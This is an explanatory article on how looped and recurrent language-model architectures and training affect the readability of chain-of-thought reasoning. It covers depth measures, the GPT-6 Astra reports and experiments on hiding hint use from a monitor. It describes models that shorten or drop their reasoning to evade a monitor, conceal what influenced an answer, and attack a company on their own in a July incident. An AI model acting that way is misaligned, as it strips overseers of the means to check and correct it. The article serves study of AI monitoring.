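A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its unreadable path grows with the length of the text, even when that text is ordinary words. Continuous thoughts lengthen the path more, because each one sends it through the whole stack of layers again. The bound on Gemma 3 1B's unreadable path would stay at 4,490 if the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but would rise to about 4.5 million if it used 1,000 continuous thoughts instead.

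These numbers describe what an architecture allows, but a model may not use all of it. The Coconut models in earlier sections, for example, hardly used their extra depth on logic puzzles. A low bound is more informative than a high one because it limits how much sequential work the model can do without writing it down, whatever it learned in training.

### What counts as readable?

These figures all depend on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. The first is whether people can answer questions about the computation from the step alone. The second is whether training pushed the step towards human language, with little pressure in other directions. They treat continuous thoughts as unreadable but say the logit lens might change that. The arithmetic vectors from the previous section might partly pass the first test, since researchers could often recover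 a solution from them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out more specific rules on its blog in September and in a paper in November. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable if it meets three conditions. First, training must have taught the model to produce material at that step that humans can understand, such as prose, code or images. Second, the model must not have gained new kinds of output since then, such as vectors or invented symbols. Third, the model must not have been modified to treat its tokens as a code for something else.

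A developer can apply these rules before training starts, with only the design and the training plan. They lead to the following decisions:

| Intermediate step | Readable? | Effect on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, even if it becomes garbled | Yes | None |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | Yes | None |
| States between loops | No | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Coconut's continuous thoughts | No | Multiplied by the number of thoughts |
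| Soft tokens | No | Multiplied by the number of steps |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought's reserved tokens | No | Multiplied by the number of steps |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Garbled reasoning counts as readable even if nobody can read it, because no one could know before training that it would become garbled. Soft tokens count as unreadable, although the untrained ones in QwQ-32B were nearly always equivalent to a single word. Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft at once, counts as readable, although Sheffield and colleagues themselves suspect it would be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning. One alternative they discuss would allow only a small number of bits through each readable step, which would exclude text diffusion but readmit the reserved tokens.

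DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, passes vectors along with its drafts. Google DeepMind researchers argue that interpretability tools can often reveal what those vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues welcome that work but doubt such tools can fully replace written reasoning, especially as models grow.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, their measure is roughly

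depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the width adds 400. Running the whole stack twice adds 8,600, which brings the total to 17,200. No open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has risen only slowly in recent years, so a second loop can add as much depth as years of ordinary scaling.

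The way a looped model caches keys and values can affect its depth more than the number of loops does, so two models with four loops each could have very different depths. In one version of Huginn, loops share their cached keys and values, so a later token's early loops can read what an earlier token's late loops produced. The unreadable path then grows with every token. Keeping only the last loop's cache, the memory-saving option described earlier for Ouro, appears to have the same effect.

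### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

This debate became public on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the claim came from an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development and identified the technique as recurrent depth, also called looping.

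Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. TNW (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

A looped model can write out its reasoning like any other model. Some of the coverage was confused about this. Kahn (2026), in a report for *Fortune*, describes the final answer as the only text that a looped model produces. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers do. Reusing layers may let the model write fewer steps, but so would making the model bigger.

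The blog Astral Codex Ten takes Pachocki's reply to mean that a looped model is no harder to monitor than an ordinary one of the same effective depth. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (the blog's made-up figure), Astra might have the equivalent of 180. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* adds that, unlike in a classic recurrent network, no hidden state builds up over the whole text.

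The reply is reassuring about the worst case, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert "a factor of two" into an actual depth. GPT-4 is also an old baseline. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra were plausibly about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a model whose design is public, which would solve the first problem.

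Many critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the models' written reasoning had been one of the few ways to reconstruct an incident in July, when several OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Pachocki and Kokotajlo had both signed the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to weigh monitorability before adopting a new architecture and to document the decision.

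### A measured decline

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI gave it more than 13,000 tasks that included instructions to change how it wrote its reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and considers it undesirable, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to mislead a monitor.

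In stress tests where the model knew about the monitor or had instructions to avoid it, its reasoning often became shorter and left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes there was no reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview states that the findings come largely from such tests and that there is no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The company also reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

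The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused the decline. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who was then working at OpenAI, also attributed it to more intelligent models, according to Gizmodo. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons, none of which is looping:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
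- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets them solve more without writing anything down.

The third reason is close to the depth argument, because a model that can do more in one pass needs to write less, whether that ability comes from better training or from more loops. To separate the effects of training and loops, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version trained the same way but without the loops, and no outsider can make that comparison.

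OpenAI's account became harder to trust in October, when the company dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and a third safety researcher. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had been raising concerns about monitorability. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. The dismissals show how much the public evidence depends on OpenAI's word, though they have no bearing on whether loops caused the decline.

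### Adding loops to the same model

Small open models allow a more direct test. In their October study of looped models, Wang and colleagues ran ByteDance's Ouro models with four, six and eight loops, changing nothing else. Most questions included the user's guess as a hint, and the guess was correct. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint.

A model may solve some questions without help, so the score first estimates the smallest share of correct answers that must be due to the hint:

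R = (pass rate with hint − pass rate without) / pass rate with hint

score = F / R, up to a maximum of 1

F is the share of correct answers whose reasoning the monitor flags. If a model passes 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, R is 75%. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%.

In one stress test, which told the model to conceal what had influenced it, the scores for Ouro-1.4B fell on three kinds of question:

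| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The drop on logic doesn't seem to come from shorter reasoning or a collapse in ability, since the reasoning grew slightly, from 10,276 to 10,592 tokens, and the pass rate fell only from 54% to 49%. Across all tasks, both models and two stress tests, changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in length or pass rate. In some examples, the four-loop model openly worked towards the user's guess, the six-loop model used the guess as a check, and the eight-loop model never mentioned it.

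This is the best available evidence that extra loops can make reasoning less revealing, but the logic test had only 50 questions. Ouro was trained with four loops, and its larger version lost half its accuracy on contest mathematics when it ran eight, so the extra loops may have disrupted its writing as well as giving it more computation. A model trained with eight loops might behave differently.

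Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same stress test, Nanbeige averaged 78.8% across the eight tasks, while the ordinary models scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without a stress test, it scored 81.4% and beat all six. The models differ in training data and ability, so this comparison is much less controlled than the one with Ouro. Still, the result fits the view that loops matter because they add depth, since two passes through 22 layers amount to 44 layers of computation, which is not unusual.

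### Training and data

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) looks at the other suspected causes. It tracks two proxies for monitorability, which are what a model can do without written reasoning and controllability. Base models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

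Architecture is therefore one of the causes, although Pachocki did not list it in September. His omission is compatible with the study if Astra's loops added only a little to the effect of better pretraining. The study weakens any claim that architecture is irrelevant, but it does not support the claim that avoiding loops would keep reasoning readable. An ordinary transformer also needs to write less as its pretraining improves.

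The proxies also have limits. Inc. Russia's report on the study notes that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading a monitor, and that the ability to change the text doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Direct tests have continued to show a decline, however. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

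Earlier OpenAI research, which Inc. Russia also describes, found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. Developers who choose the smaller model can monitor it more easily, but it needs more computation for the same result, and a company that answers millions of requests has to pay for that computation every time.
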